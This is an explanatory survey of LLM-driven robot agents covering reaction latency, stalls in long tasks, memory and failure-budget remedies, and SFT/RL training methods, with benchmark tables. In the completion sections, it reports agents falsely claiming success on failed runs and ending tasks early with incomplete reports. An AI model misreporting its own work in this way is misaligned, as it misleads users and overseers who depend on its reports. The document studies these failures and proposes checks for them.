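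The *VLASH* calculation covers the robot's own movements, which are available to the harness in advance. The calculation can't predict where a rolling cup will go, so the VLA still aims at the cup's position in an old image.

Smooth movement is also easy to confuse with quick reaction. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time VLAs has concentrated on smoothness and often neglected how soon the robot responds to a change. Suppose a robot moves without pausing and starts a new prediction every 0.5 seconds, and each prediction takes 0.08 seconds. If a cup starts to roll just after the robot takes an image, the next image comes 0.5 seconds later and the new movements 0.08 seconds after that, so the robot can take up to 0.58 seconds to react. Pausing for each prediction would lengthen the longest delay only to 0.66 seconds. To react much faster, the robot has to take images more often. Starting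 each prediction as soon as the last one ends would cut the longest delay to 0.16 seconds.

### Fewer responses or quicker ones

The model can also send several calls in one response. At the dining table, it could pick up and place each cup with a single response, reducing the number of responses from eight to five. At 15 seconds of thinking per response, the task would take 5 × 15 + 7 × 9 = 138 seconds, compared with 183 for one call at a time. Most models also finished faster with programs in the ALRM tests, where no grasp could fail. On a real table, a batch that continues after a missed grasp could lose more time than it saves.

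Reducing the model's reasoning is simpler. When Aggarwal and Welleck lowered Astra's reasoning effort from extra high to low, the average attempt fell from 7.2 minutes to 4.3 and its cost from $4.50 to $2.76. The pass rate at normal speed dropped by one percentage point. The same change could hurt performance far more when the world stays still while the model reasons, as it mostly does at the dining table, since it lowered Astra's score on paused games by 17 points.

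Smaller models aren't always faster over a whole attempt. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.07 per attempt but took 6.4 minutes, longer than Astra at low effort, and passed 1% of games. Qwen3.5-9B took 75.9 minutes and passed none.

Faster responses also stop helping once a model's other weaknesses limit its score. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested, the fastest responded in 0.249 seconds and scored 7.42, while a larger model that took 0.82 seconds had the highest score, 16.62. No model that took more than one second scored above 5.95. In these games, a model had to respond within about a second to have much chance of a high score, but below that, the quality of its choices mattered more than saving another half-second.

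### Interrupting when something changes

Instead of calling the model at regular intervals, the harness can let a plan run and call the model only when something unexpected happens, such as the load on the hand suddenly dropping or a person stepping into the arm's path. It would first cancel the movement, which takes a fraction of a second, and then give the model time to decide what to do. This works well for an arm that can safely stop, but a robot that is losing its balance needs an immediate correction from its local controller.

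Zheng et al. use a gentler version, in which a fast module carries out a stored plan while a language model monitors for changes and sends corrections without halting the plan. The robot doesn't stop for harmless events, but it may keep doing the wrong thing until the correction arrives.

The triggers need carefully chosen thresholds. If the harness stops whenever a cup appears to move by 1 cm, small errors in the camera's position estimate will repeatedly trigger false alarms, and each one at the dining table adds at least 6 seconds of thinking. If the threshold is 20 cm, the cup may fall to the floor before the harness stops.

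A model can also write its own triggers. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code during the games, using the same screenshots, mouse and keyboard as before. For the keyboard with moving keys, it wrote a script that searched the screen for each key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra's pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%, while the weaker Luna's rose only from 1% to 5%.

Even with code, Astra remained far below the 75% it reached when the games paused. Such scripts are hard to write when the important detail is hard to extract from an image or when the model can't anticipate what will happen. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a gripper has lost its cup, but recognising that a child is about to reach for a hot cup is much harder.

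## Why do long tasks stall, and what gets them moving again?

An agent stalls when it keeps acting for many steps without getting closer to the goal, even though each step may look reasonable by itself. The table-setting agent stalls, for example, if it attempts the same impossible grasp until its three minutes run out. A single-step error is one call that was wrong or didn't work, such as a missed grasp that the agent notices and retries, losing one step.

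A harness could detect stalls by counting finished subtasks, but a search subtask isn't finished until the agent finds the object. An agent that has ruled out two cupboards has made progress, so the harness would also have to count what the agent has learned. How long the harness should wait before flagging a stall also depends on the task. In EmbodiedExploreGym, where Ji and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents a map, GPT-6-Sol averaged about 54 decisions per task and tasks averaged 4.72 subtasks, or roughly 11 decisions per subtask. An alarm set to go off after five decisions without a finished subtask would therefore go off very often.

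### The picture in 2025

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) tested 24 models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Two of the environments offer ready-made household skills, and the other two, navigation and moving a robot arm, require small movements. The models did well with the household skills but badly with the arm, where the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%.

*EmbodiedBench* sorts 110 failed GPT-4o episodes, ten from each of 11 groups of tasks, into errors of perception, reasoning and planning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page shows such errors in runs by other models. In one task, the arm had to stack a maroon cylinder and a navy one. Gemini 2.0 Flash took the wrong cylinder for the navy one, an error of perception, and then made a sensible plan based on that mistake. In another task, the robot had to put a pan containing an apple in the fridge. Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick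 up the pan, pick up the apple, and then put the apple in the pan. The plan never puts the pan down, so a robot that can hold only one thing would fail at the second pick-up. None of the models on the page completed that task.

The cause of a failure isn't always visible in what the model wrote. In the stacking task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B listed the same four cylinders at the same coordinates and chose the same order. Only Qwen succeeded, so the difference must have come later, in the movements.

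Sorting failures by ability also doesn't show what happened after the first mistake. Misreading a colour once and misreading it 20 times in a row would both count as perception errors, but only the second is a stall.

In 2026, Gu and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 300 tasks in each of the two household environments, EB-Habitat and EB-ALFRED. It completed 50.0% of the tasks in EB-Habitat and 54.7% in EB-ALFRED. In EB-Habitat it completed 90% of the basic tasks but only 40% of the long ones. In EB-ALFRED it completed 60% of the basic tasks and 62% of the long ones, so long tasks are evidently not always harder. Each of these groups has 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the gap in EB-Habitat is far too large to be chance.

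### How one mistake spoils the rest of a task

EmbodiedExploreGym is more recent and tests larger models. Its 307 tasks take place in 11 scenes, including a hospital, a supermarket and a village. The navigation tools handle path planning, so it mostly tests whether the agent can keep a long task on course. The table shows results for eight of the 12 models, as percentages. The last column covers 52 tasks in which the agent has to remember what it saw earlier or find its way back to a place.

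| Model | Tasks completed | Subtasks completed | Memory tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 67.4 | 78.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 63.5 | 74.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | 70.3 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.3 | 75.1 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.0 | 60.2 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14.0 | 37.6 | 0 |

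The models differ most on the memory tasks. The harness kept every earlier screenshot and tool result in the context, so the information was nearly always still there. The weaker models apparently failed to use it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed more subtasks than GPT-6 Astra but fewer whole tasks. A model can do well on most parts of a task and still omit the one the others depend on.

Failures also seem to cluster. If Gemini-4-Argon failed each subtask independently 21% of the time, it would complete a task of average length only about a third of the time. It completed twice that share, so its failed subtasks must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. This would happen partly because some tasks are harder than others, and probably also because one failure causes the next. Ji and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review all 100 of Gemini-4-Argon's failed episodes, and it attributed 63 to an earlier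 error that the agent never corrected. It attributed 15 to the environment or tools, 12 to errors in interacting with the environment, and 10 to a bad decision at that point. These labels are one model's judgement, but the first category is so much larger than the others that the ranking is probably right.

Agents also failed when they had the information they needed and plenty of time left. In 105 of the tasks, six models had all received every reply they needed from other characters by step 40, which left them at least 60 more steps. GPT-6 Astra completed 88 of these tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 70.

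### Six kinds of stall

The examples below come from Ji et al., Gu et al., and Lima et al. Lima et al. ran a language model on a mobile robot arm called Mobipick.

| Kind of stall | What happened | Logged by |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a call that keeps failing | An agent that needs a hammer keeps attempting pick-ups that the simulator rejects | Gu and colleagues |
| Searching places already searched | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a good view of an advertising column at step 32, wants a closer one at step 71, goes back to the street entrance at step 89, and is still inspecting at step 100 | Ji and colleagues |
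| Losing track of what is done | Kimi K3 turns 90° inside a kiosk and writes "I have left the kiosk"; at step 81 it is still giving the clerk inside a message meant for a man outside | Ji and colleagues |
| Acting on something that has changed | Mobipick puts a box on a table it has been filling with objects, without looking at the table again | Lima and colleagues |
| Undoing earlier work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash climbs onto a platform to reach a woman, drops off the other side, and climbs back up, over and over | Ji and colleagues |
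| Declaring completion too early | Qwen3.8-Max hands in a report without the required details, is thanked for it, and calls `finish_task` with 16 steps left | Ji and colleagues |

The last of these is not strictly a stall, because the agent stops acting, but it often has the same cause as losing track, which is a false belief about what the agent has done. The mistake in the Mobipick example did no harm because the table still had plenty of room. If someone had moved a cup, the robot would have reached for an empty spot, and an agent that trusted its old record might have kept reaching there.

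Kimi and DeepSeek needed different kinds of help. Kimi was wrong about where it was, although the tool had reported that its position hadn't changed. A correct record of its position would have helped. DeepSeek needed another way to reach the woman. At step 81 it correctly identified the problem, writing "I keep dropping off the platform", but then tried another version of the same approach.

### Out-of-date information on a real robot

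The Mobipick trial was one of seven experiments, four with Mobipick and three with a simulated farm robot. Lima and colleagues were looking for strengths and weaknesses and did not measure success rates. OpenAI's o3 chose the actions. It received the state of the room as short statements, such as that the multimeter is on table 1, which the software derived from the robot's latest camera views.

The longest Mobipick task was to bring every object on three tables to table 2. The robot carried several objects at a time in a box, found a bleach bottle that wasn't mentioned in the prompt, and continued after a taut cable caused an emergency stop. However, it put the box down on table 2 without checking for space. It sometimes did the same in a shorter task, bringing a multimeter in a box to table 2, although the prompt included a rule to check first.

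The robot could also plan around what it wouldn't be able to see. In one experiment, after packing a multimeter into a box, it had to carry the box to table 2. It couldn't look at the table while holding the box, because turning the arm to point the camera would have tipped the multimeter out. So it inspected table 2 first and then fetched the box.

The farm robot's model learned about events such as a low battery only when it called a tool to check, and it couldn't do that during a drive. If the battery ran low just after the robot set off, the robot would keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended.

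### When the agent believes it has finished

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, measured how often agents were wrong about having finished. Their simulated robot had one arm on a moving base and worked in a home with a kitchen and a living room. The model got text descriptions instead of images, and called tools to look around, move, grab and place. The simulator attached an object to the arm whenever the arm came close enough, so the robot couldn't drop anything.

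The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves. If the robot succeeded, the second task followed directly, which was to swap the mug and the cube. Because the robot could hold only one object at a time, it had to find a temporary place for the other.

| Model | First task completed | Second task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 runs |
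| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 runs | 66.2% of 320 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 runs | 75.5% of 306 runs |

When the agent ended a task, it had to state whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared its answer with the simulator's record. Every model that failed any runs reported success in at least some of them. DeepSeek reported success every time, including in the 75 or so runs of the second task that it failed.

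Some agents also would not start the second task because they treated it as already done. Having just finished the first task seems to have caused this error. The researchers repeated the instruction up to ten times before recording a failure.

These models date from 2025, and the researchers ran compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, which may have performed worse than the full models. But Qwen3.8-Max made the same sort of mistake in late 2026. The person who received its incomplete report replied, "Your statement has been recorded, thank you." The model treated this acknowledgement of receipt as evidence that the report was complete.

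A second model could check for this before the episode ends. Lima and colleagues added o4-mini as a critic for a related problem, in which o3 explained how to do a task and then stopped without moving. The critic reads the log and the user's goal and can send the agent back to work, but it lets the agent stop if the agent has made a reasonable attempt and is blocked. Because the critic sees only the log, a false statement there could mislead it too.

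### Keeping notes during the task

An agent that loses track of what it has done needs a record it can rely on. The Thea harness keeps one called Task Notes. At the start of a task, the harness clears the notes and writes down the goal. After each tool result, it adds a line with the outcome, and the model reads the notes before each decision. For the dining table, they might look like this:

```text
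Goal: set the table for three
Phase: placing the third cup
- cup_1 placed at the left seat; camera check passed
- cup_2 placed at the middle seat; camera check passed
- cup_3 pick-up failed twice: out of reach
```

The notes help only if they are true. Suppose the second line is wrong because the camera check misidentified a bowl as the cup. The model then has no reason to look at the middle seat again, so the mistake can last for the rest of the episode. Without notes, the model might have noticed the bowl in the next picture. Kimi's sentence about having left the kiosk would have been just as harmful in a note.

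A harness can reduce this risk by recording where each line came from, so that "the camera check passed" carries more weight than "the model believes". It can also tell the model to remove a line when new evidence contradicts it, as Gu and colleagues' system does. Thea's harness writes its notes from tool results, which is an advantage over REAL, where the model writes its own. Wang and colleagues did not run Thea without its notes, so the notes' effect on success is unknown.

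### Recording where the agent has looked

Suppose a cup could be in any of 12 cupboards. An agent that remembers which ones it has opened needs 6.5 tries on average to find the cup. An agent that picks at random each time needs 12 on average, and has a 35% chance of not finding the cup in its first 12 tries. At 15 seconds per try, remembering saves about a minute and a half on average, which is half the time allowed for setting the table.

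One of Thea's logs shows an orderly search. A user asked for a power bank that wasn't in the scene graph. The robot opened the upper drawer of a cabinet, saw that the power bank wasn't there, closed the drawer, and found it in the lower one. Searching two drawers barely tests memory, though. No experiment here adds a search record to an agent and measures the difference, but indirect evidence suggests that it would help. GPT-6-Sol made fewer decisions with the map that Ji and colleagues provided, and the script that solved every ALFWorld game worked through a ranked list of places in order.

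A strict record can also stop the agent from finding something. When the agent searches the right cupboard, it might have a 10% chance of overlooking the cup, crossing the cupboard off the list and never going back. The record should therefore include how well the agent looked, such as "upper shelf seen, back of lower shelf hidden", and when it looked, because people move things. Before finishing the long Mobipick task, the robot went back to table 1 to make sure nothing was left. The trip turned out to be unnecessary, but it was a sensible check after so long.

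### Limiting repeated failures

Telling an agent not to repeat itself is the simplest way to stop repetition, but it does not always work. The system prompt in EmbodiedExploreGym has a rule against repeating navigation that keeps failing, yet DeepSeek still spent dozens of steps on the platform. Lima and colleagues ended their prompt with a list of past mistakes to avoid, including calling the event check over and over, but the model kept doing it after several rounds of changes to the prompt.

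Thea instead enforces its limit in the harness, which stops the loop once the agent has used up its failure budget. Wang and colleagues don't report how much difference this makes.

The choice of what the harness counts matters as much as the limit. On the platform, DeepSeek issued commands to move forward 400 cm, then 300 cm, then 350 cm. Because the distances differed, a counter for identical calls would never have reached two, but a counter for identical results would have risen each time the agent ended up in the same place.

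A limit can also make the agent give up too soon. Ji and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini-4-Argon had to ask a staff member about a meeting time. Both started from the same position and had trouble getting close enough to talk. Astra stopped at step 12 and correctly reported that it hadn't completed the task. Gemini kept going, and at step 30 it chose a crosswalk stripe beside the staff member as its destination instead of the staff member herself. Its next attempt to talk to her worked. A harness that ended the episode after a few failed approaches, instead of only blocking repeats, would have prevented that success.

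### Changing the plan or asking someone

Gemini's use of the crosswalk is an example of replanning, in which the agent responds to a failure by trying another route to the same goal. Current models can do this, but not dependably. Ji and colleagues selected 35 tasks in which each of six models had a failed conversation before getting its first required reply. Gemini-4-Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 went on to get a required reply in 17 of the 35, and Kimi K3 in eight. These tasks were difficult for all six models, but the tool clearly reported each failed conversation, so the difficulty was in deciding how to respond. A wrong turn produces no such message and would probably be harder to recover from.

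A failure message doesn't always change the plan. When a user asked Mobipick for "any tool I can use to screw with", it chose a screwdriver over a power drill and planned a grasp that would have driven the arm into the table. The user pressed the emergency stop. The robot detected this and waited, but it could tell only that something was wrong, not what. Once the user released the stop, it went for the screwdriver again. It switched to the drill only when the user said they preferred it.

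The robot could have avoided the problem by asking which tool the user wanted. In one of Thea's logs, a user asks for a bottle of water, but there isn't any. On its third step, the robot asks which other drink to bring, the user chooses orange juice, and the robot delivers it. Searching for water could have taken the rest of the episode.

Neither study measured how much asking improves success, and asking has drawbacks. Thea waits for the user to answer, so a 30-second delay would use up a sixth of the time for setting the table. Thea also saves settled answers as preferences so that it doesn't have to ask twice, but then a guest who wants water could get orange juice because another person chose it the week before.

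### Reusing experience from earlier tasks

EmbodiExp, the system built by Gu and colleagues, is the remedy with the best measurements. After each practice task, a language model divides the record into subgoals and saves what worked and what failed. Each saved entry has four fields. An entry for a teacup might read:

```text
Subgoal:  pick up a cup
Requires: the hand is empty; the cup's location is known
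Policy:   move next to the cup before calling the pick-up;
          don't repeat a pick-up rejected for distance
Produces: the cup is in the hand
```

During a new task, the agent keeps a list of facts that its observations support. It retrieves the three advice entries most similar to its current subgoal and uses the highest-ranked one whose requirements are all on the list and whose result is not. It then checks whether the result occurred. If so, it adds the result to the list, where it may satisfy another entry's requirements. For instance, once the agent is holding a cup, it can use advice about placing cups.

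Success rose from 50.0% to 68.0% in EB-Habitat and from 54.7% to 68.3% in EB-ALFRED. On EB-Habitat's long tasks it went from 40% to 70%, or from 20 tasks to 35. Tasks that described objects indirectly gained just as much, rising from 36% to 66%. To see which parts mattered, Gu and colleagues removed the two checks. These are the percentages for EB-Habitat:

| How the agent uses stored advice | All tasks | Long tasks |
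|---|---|---|
| No stored advice | 50.0 | 40 |
| Uses the most similar entry | 58.3 | 46 |
| Also checks whether the result came about | 56.7 | 40 |
| Also checks whether the entry's requirements hold | 64.3 | 58 |
| Makes both checks | 68.0 | 70 |

Checking results helped only when the agent also used the verified facts to decide which advice applied, and then it made a large difference on long tasks. This is also the closest thing to a measurement of task notes, and it suggests that an accurate record of what has been done helps little unless the agent consults it when choosing what to do next. Gu and colleagues did not test the record and the checks without any stored advice, so some of the gain credited to experience may come from the record and checks themselves.

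Failed practice tasks were useful too. When the system learned only from successful ones, it completed 62.7% of EB-Habitat tasks instead of 68.0%. A failed task often contains subgoals that went well and evidence of what to avoid.

The practice tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, sometimes in the same rooms, so the advice may have fit unusually well. But Gu and colleagues also ran the system on VIGIL, a benchmark where practice and test scenes never overlapped and the agent got no message about whether an action had worked. Success there rose from 31.6% to 40.8%.

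EmbodiExp raised the average number of model calls per EB-Habitat episode from 7.3 to 17.4 and cut the average number of actions from 16.0 to 13.7. If each call took 6 seconds and each action took 9, the extra calls would add about 60 seconds and the saved actions would take off about 20. With only three minutes to set a table, an agent could end up worse off because of the added time.

Stored advice can also mislead an agent. With EmbodiExp, the agent solved 62 EB-Habitat tasks that it had failed without it, but failed eight that it had previously solved. EmbodiSkill, another system in the comparison, lowered success in EB-ALFRED from 54.7% to 51.0%.

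Shaji and colleagues' agents saved a searchable report of each task, including whether they believed they had succeeded. With up to three earlier runs in memory, the agents generally made fewer tool calls, but the effect on success was inconclusive. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen did slightly better on the first task and slightly worse on the second. The reduction in calls is less impressive than it sounds because the objects started in the same places every time.

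The researchers suspect that false reports of success spoiled the memory. DeepSeek failed about a quarter of its runs of the second task and reported every one as a success. If three such reports went into memory, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one presented a failed plan as one that worked. Shaji and colleagues propose having a person or a separate model check each report before the agent saves it. EmbodiExp already checks each entry against the observations from the practice task, and can reject advice even from a successful task if the evidence doesn't support it.

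## Can a model be trained to run the loop better?

EmbodiExp's stored advice, like any prompt, changes a model's input but not its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Training changes the weights, using records of observations, reasoning and calls.

Researchers usually train small models, which are cheaper to run and may fit on a robot's own computer. They tend to start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. *ERA* (2025) used this order to narrow the performance gap between small and large models.

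### Copying successful episodes

Suppose x_t is everything the model reads at step t, and y_t is the recorded response, including the reasoning and the call. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(y_(t,k) | x_t, y_(t,<k))

where y_(t,k) is the k-th token of the response, y_(t,<k) is the part before it, and N is the total number of response tokens. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each recorded token. An episode of 12 steps supplies 12 examples.

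This loss measures how well the model predicts each token, not whether its actions succeed. If the recorded action is to pick up `cup_2` and the model gives `cup_3` a higher probability, that error may add no more to the loss than an unexpected adjective in the reasoning. Successful episodes also contain few mistakes, so a model that drops a cup can end up in a situation that no example covered. Mi and colleagues added reinforcement learning to REAL partly for this reason.

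### One reward for a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, the model runs episodes itself, and training makes the responses from better episodes more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts to set the table succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In the simplest version, every token the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's score. If all eight attempts fail, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing, which is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning.

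When training spreads one reward evenly over an episode, it treats every step as equally responsible for the outcome. It therefore encourages a pointless trip to the kitchen if the attempt succeeded, and discourages two good cup placements if the agent went on to drop the third cup. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the weakness of the method. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

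Discounting doesn't solve this problem, because it gives less credit to steps further from the reward regardless of what the model did in them. *SLEA-RL* (2026) writes the credit for step t of a T-step episode as γ^(T−t) · R. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the first step of a successful 30-step episode gets 0.75 and the last gets 1.

Averaging over episodes can show which steps help, but it takes a long time. Suppose grasping a cup by the handle works 90% of the time and grasping it by the rim works 70% of the time. An agent that checks the grasp immediately needs about 30 tries of each kind before the gap is twice its standard error. If the agent learns only whether the whole task succeeded, and the rest of the task succeeds half the time, it needs about 190 of each. If the rest succeeds only a fifth of the time, it needs about 670.

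One remedy is a critic, a second model that estimates the chance of success after each step, so that a step gets credit for raising the estimate. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a critic and relies on its estimates only as far as they prove reliable. But *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers typically have to train a critic from scratch for each environment. Yan and colleagues instead compare what happened after different attempts reached the same state. When they have only one continuation from a state, they use the score for the whole episode.

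### SEEA-R1: trying several calls from the same point

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEEA-R1*, get rewards for intermediate steps by searching a tree of possible actions. They trained models with seven billion parameters on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, in both its text version and a version with images. Each search repeats four stages 30 times:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the beginning of the task, the search follows the actions with the highest value of Q + c · √(ln N_parent / (1 + N)). Q is an action's average return so far, N is how often the search has tried it, N_parent is the count for the action before it, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have worked, and the second favours ones the search has rarely tried.
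2. **Expansion.** On reaching the end of a branch, the search executes the action there, records the observation, and has the model propose up to five next actions.
3. **Simulation.** The model plays on until it completes the task, gives up or reaches the depth limit of 30 steps.
4. **Backup.** The search passes the result back along the branch and updates Q for every action on it.

Training then applies the GRPO formula to actions proposed at the same point, with Q as the reward. Suppose the agent is at the table and three possible calls have Q values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The formula gives them scores of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so the model becomes more likely to choose the first call there, even though that call doesn't finish the task.

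The search needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy in a game, but a robot that has broken a cup can't go back and try the other branch. Tian and colleagues tried replacing the simulator with Kling, a video-generating model, but objects vanished, extra robot arms appeared, and a clip of 5 to 10 seconds could take 10 to 30 minutes to generate.

Video models have since become more useful for this. In *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model inside a newer video model. In scenes from a game that they had left out of the original training data, the trained model's average distance from the correct endpoint fell from 48.9 movement units to 13.4. But this model writes its whole route in advance from one image, so the result provides little evidence about recovering from mistakes in a closed loop.

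### Replacing the simulator's reward

SEEA-R1's search still needs a signal for whether an attempt succeeded. The ALFWorld simulator provides one, but a home does not. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that reads the history of an episode, writes some reasoning, and outputs "success", "continue" or "failure". The table shows percentage success rates on games outside the training set.

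| Agent | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.6 | 24 |
| Seven-billion-parameter model before training | 75.4 | 11.6 |
| SEEA-R1 with the simulator's rewards | 85.1 | 36.2 |
| SEEA-R1 with the learned reward model | 80.3 | 23.9 |

The learned rewards retained about half of the gain. With an untrained reward model that was never updated, the agent did well at first and then got worse, because training kept reinforcing the reward model's mistakes. Even the version that worked may have depended on the simulator, since the data for updating the two models included the simulator's true rewards.

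The search data helped more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In one comparison on the image version, Tree-GRPO peaked at 32.5%, while supervised fine-tuning on data from the same kind of search peaked at 16.8%.

SEEA-R1's lead over GPT-4o on text is two games out of 134, and GPT-4o solved 93.3% when another method put a general plan in its prompt. The skills barely transferred to EmbodiedEval, a benchmark with different scenes and tasks, where the score rose from 18.29% to 19.88%, still below GPT-4o's 25%. Training also lowered the model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 58 to 48.5.

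### REAL: learning to search and ask

Mi and colleagues trained REAL's eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for tasks such as finding a particular notebook and taking it to a particular cabinet. A rule-based planner with full access to the simulator produced the training examples, which were successful episodes in six homes. When the target was out of view, the planner inspected the candidates in random order, so the examples included searching. A language model made some instructions vague and added questions to the user.

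Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the reasoning for each step. It had the correct next call and hidden facts about the target, so the reasoning in the training traces explains decisions the planner had already made.

After its reasoning, the model outputs a running summary and one call. Adapted to a teacup, this might be:

```json
{
  "summary": {
    "History": "1) Reached table_1. 2) Found three cups: markers 1, 2, 3.",
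    "New Schedule": "1) Approach the white cup. 2) Pick it up. 3) Go to cabinet_2. 4) Place it.",
    "Current subtask": "Approach the white cup (marker 2)."
  },
  "next_action": {"tool_name": "gaze_at", "args": {"marker_id": "2"}}
}
```

During reinforcement learning, the simulator gave rewards throughout each episode. Each required change, such as the cup leaving the table or arriving in the cabinet, earned 1.5 points. A useful question to the user earned 1 point, and the simulator deducted 2 points for putting an object in the wrong place. However, the training method added these up and applied one score to the whole episode. The score could therefore distinguish an episode that nearly succeeded from one that made little progress, but it didn't credit the specific steps that had earned the points.

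The test used 241 tasks in a home outside the training set. The columns give percentages for tasks with lookalike furniture, tasks with lookalike furniture and objects, tasks that involve opening or closing something, and tasks with vague instructions.

| Model | Furniture | Furniture and objects | Open or close | Vague | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 81.9 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
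| GPT-5, prompted | 68.1 | 30.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 30.6 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| One pass of fine-tuning | 45.8 | 30.4 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| Two passes of fine-tuning | 65.3 | 28.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 33.9 | 41.7 | 56.9 | 49.0 |

Training raised the number of tasks the small model completed from one to 118. The evidence for reinforcement learning in particular is much weaker, because a second pass of fine-tuning reached 117. Mi and colleagues argue that the second pass made the model worse at telling lookalike objects apart, but the drop from 30.4% to 28.6% is a difference of one task.

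The final model scored higher than the prompted models only on vague instructions, where it completed 37 of 65 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro completed 35. That difference is too small to show which is better. The final model did learn to ask the user questions, which it did in 15.8% of its practice episodes. In 90.3% of those episodes, it had correctly identified several possible targets.

Reinforcement learning did little to improve the model's visual perception, partly because the researchers kept the image encoder fixed. In 94.3% of 4,431 failed practice episodes, the model performed the right sequence of actions with the wrong object. The trained agent also still stalled sometimes. In one test, it picked up a dog figurine and went back and forth between two desks without putting it down.

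Without further training of the main model, REAL completed 47 of 60 episodes on a physical two-armed robot. A version of π0.5, fine-tuned on 980 human-controlled demonstrations, handled the grasping. Only two of the 13 failures came from the main model misreading the scene, and the rest came from failed movements, timeouts or not asking when it should have. The robot completed every physical task with lookalike objects, compared with 33.9% in simulation, so the physical scenes were probably easier. The researchers didn't run a prompted general model on the robot for comparison.

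### Embodied-R1.5: one model in three roles

*Embodied-R1.5* (Yuan et al., 2026) also started from Qwen3-VL-8B but trained it on separate skills instead of complete episodes. About 800,000 of the training examples concern mistakes. Software made some of these by taking a correct plan and leaving out a step, swapping two steps or changing an object. The model had to detect the error, locate it and suggest a correction.

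The reinforcement learning stage rewarded single answers. For example, when the model had to point to a cup's handle, its reward depended on the average distance d from the correct point, on a scale where the image is 1,000 units across:

reward = (150 − d) / 110, limited to between 0 and 1

An answer 95 units away earns half the reward. Because each answer gets its own reward, this stage avoids the problem of assigning credit over a long episode, but it doesn't teach the model how an early choice affects a later one. It raised the average planning score from 62.6 to 65.3 and the pointing score from 69.0 to 72.8.

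The harness then uses the same model in three roles. The Planner divides the task into subtasks and updates them after each one. The Grounder marks where to grasp or draws a path, which a separate controller follows. The Corrector checks recent images during the movement and returns SUCCESS, PROCESS or FAIL. A failure goes into a short memory, and the Planner decides whether to retry or change the plan.

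The verdicts are like those in Thea, but here the model that made the plan also gives them, as in RoboClaw. Yuan and colleagues expect the shared context to help the model identify causes, but they don't compare it with an independent judge.

In one demonstration, a robot followed a ten-step recipe for milk tea. Its first attempt to press the dispenser switch failed, the Corrector detected the failure, and the second attempt worked. The long demonstrations have no success rates. In shorter tests with six trials each, the robot succeeded all six times at picking and placing, four times at separating stacked cups, and once at opening a cabinet door. Those tests also included two older robot-trained models, Embodied-R1 and RoboBrain 2.0.

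### Are the trained models still ahead?

None of these comparisons includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

| Trained system | General models it faced | How current they are | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEA-R1 | GPT-4o | Long outdated | Slightly ahead on text, clearly ahead with images |
| REAL | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and others | About a year old or more | Behind overall, about level on vague instructions |
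| Embodied-R1.5 | GPT-5.4, on questions only | Newer, but replaced by GPT-6 | Ahead on planning and far ahead on pointing |
| EmbodiedWorld-200K | Gemini 3.5, on routes written in advance | Newer, but replaced by Gemini 4 | Ahead on three of four measures |

Some of these leads existed before the training. On pointing, Embodied-R1.5 averaged 72.8 and GPT-5.4 averaged 26.3, but Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 59.2 without that training. The small model that Feng and colleagues started from also beat Gemini 3.5 on three measures before any extra training.

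Meanwhile, general models have improved quickly. On REAL's tasks, the total rose from 77 for GPT-4o to 140 for Gemini 3 Pro with prompting alone. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at robot-dog tasks that people had completed less than a year before. It still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

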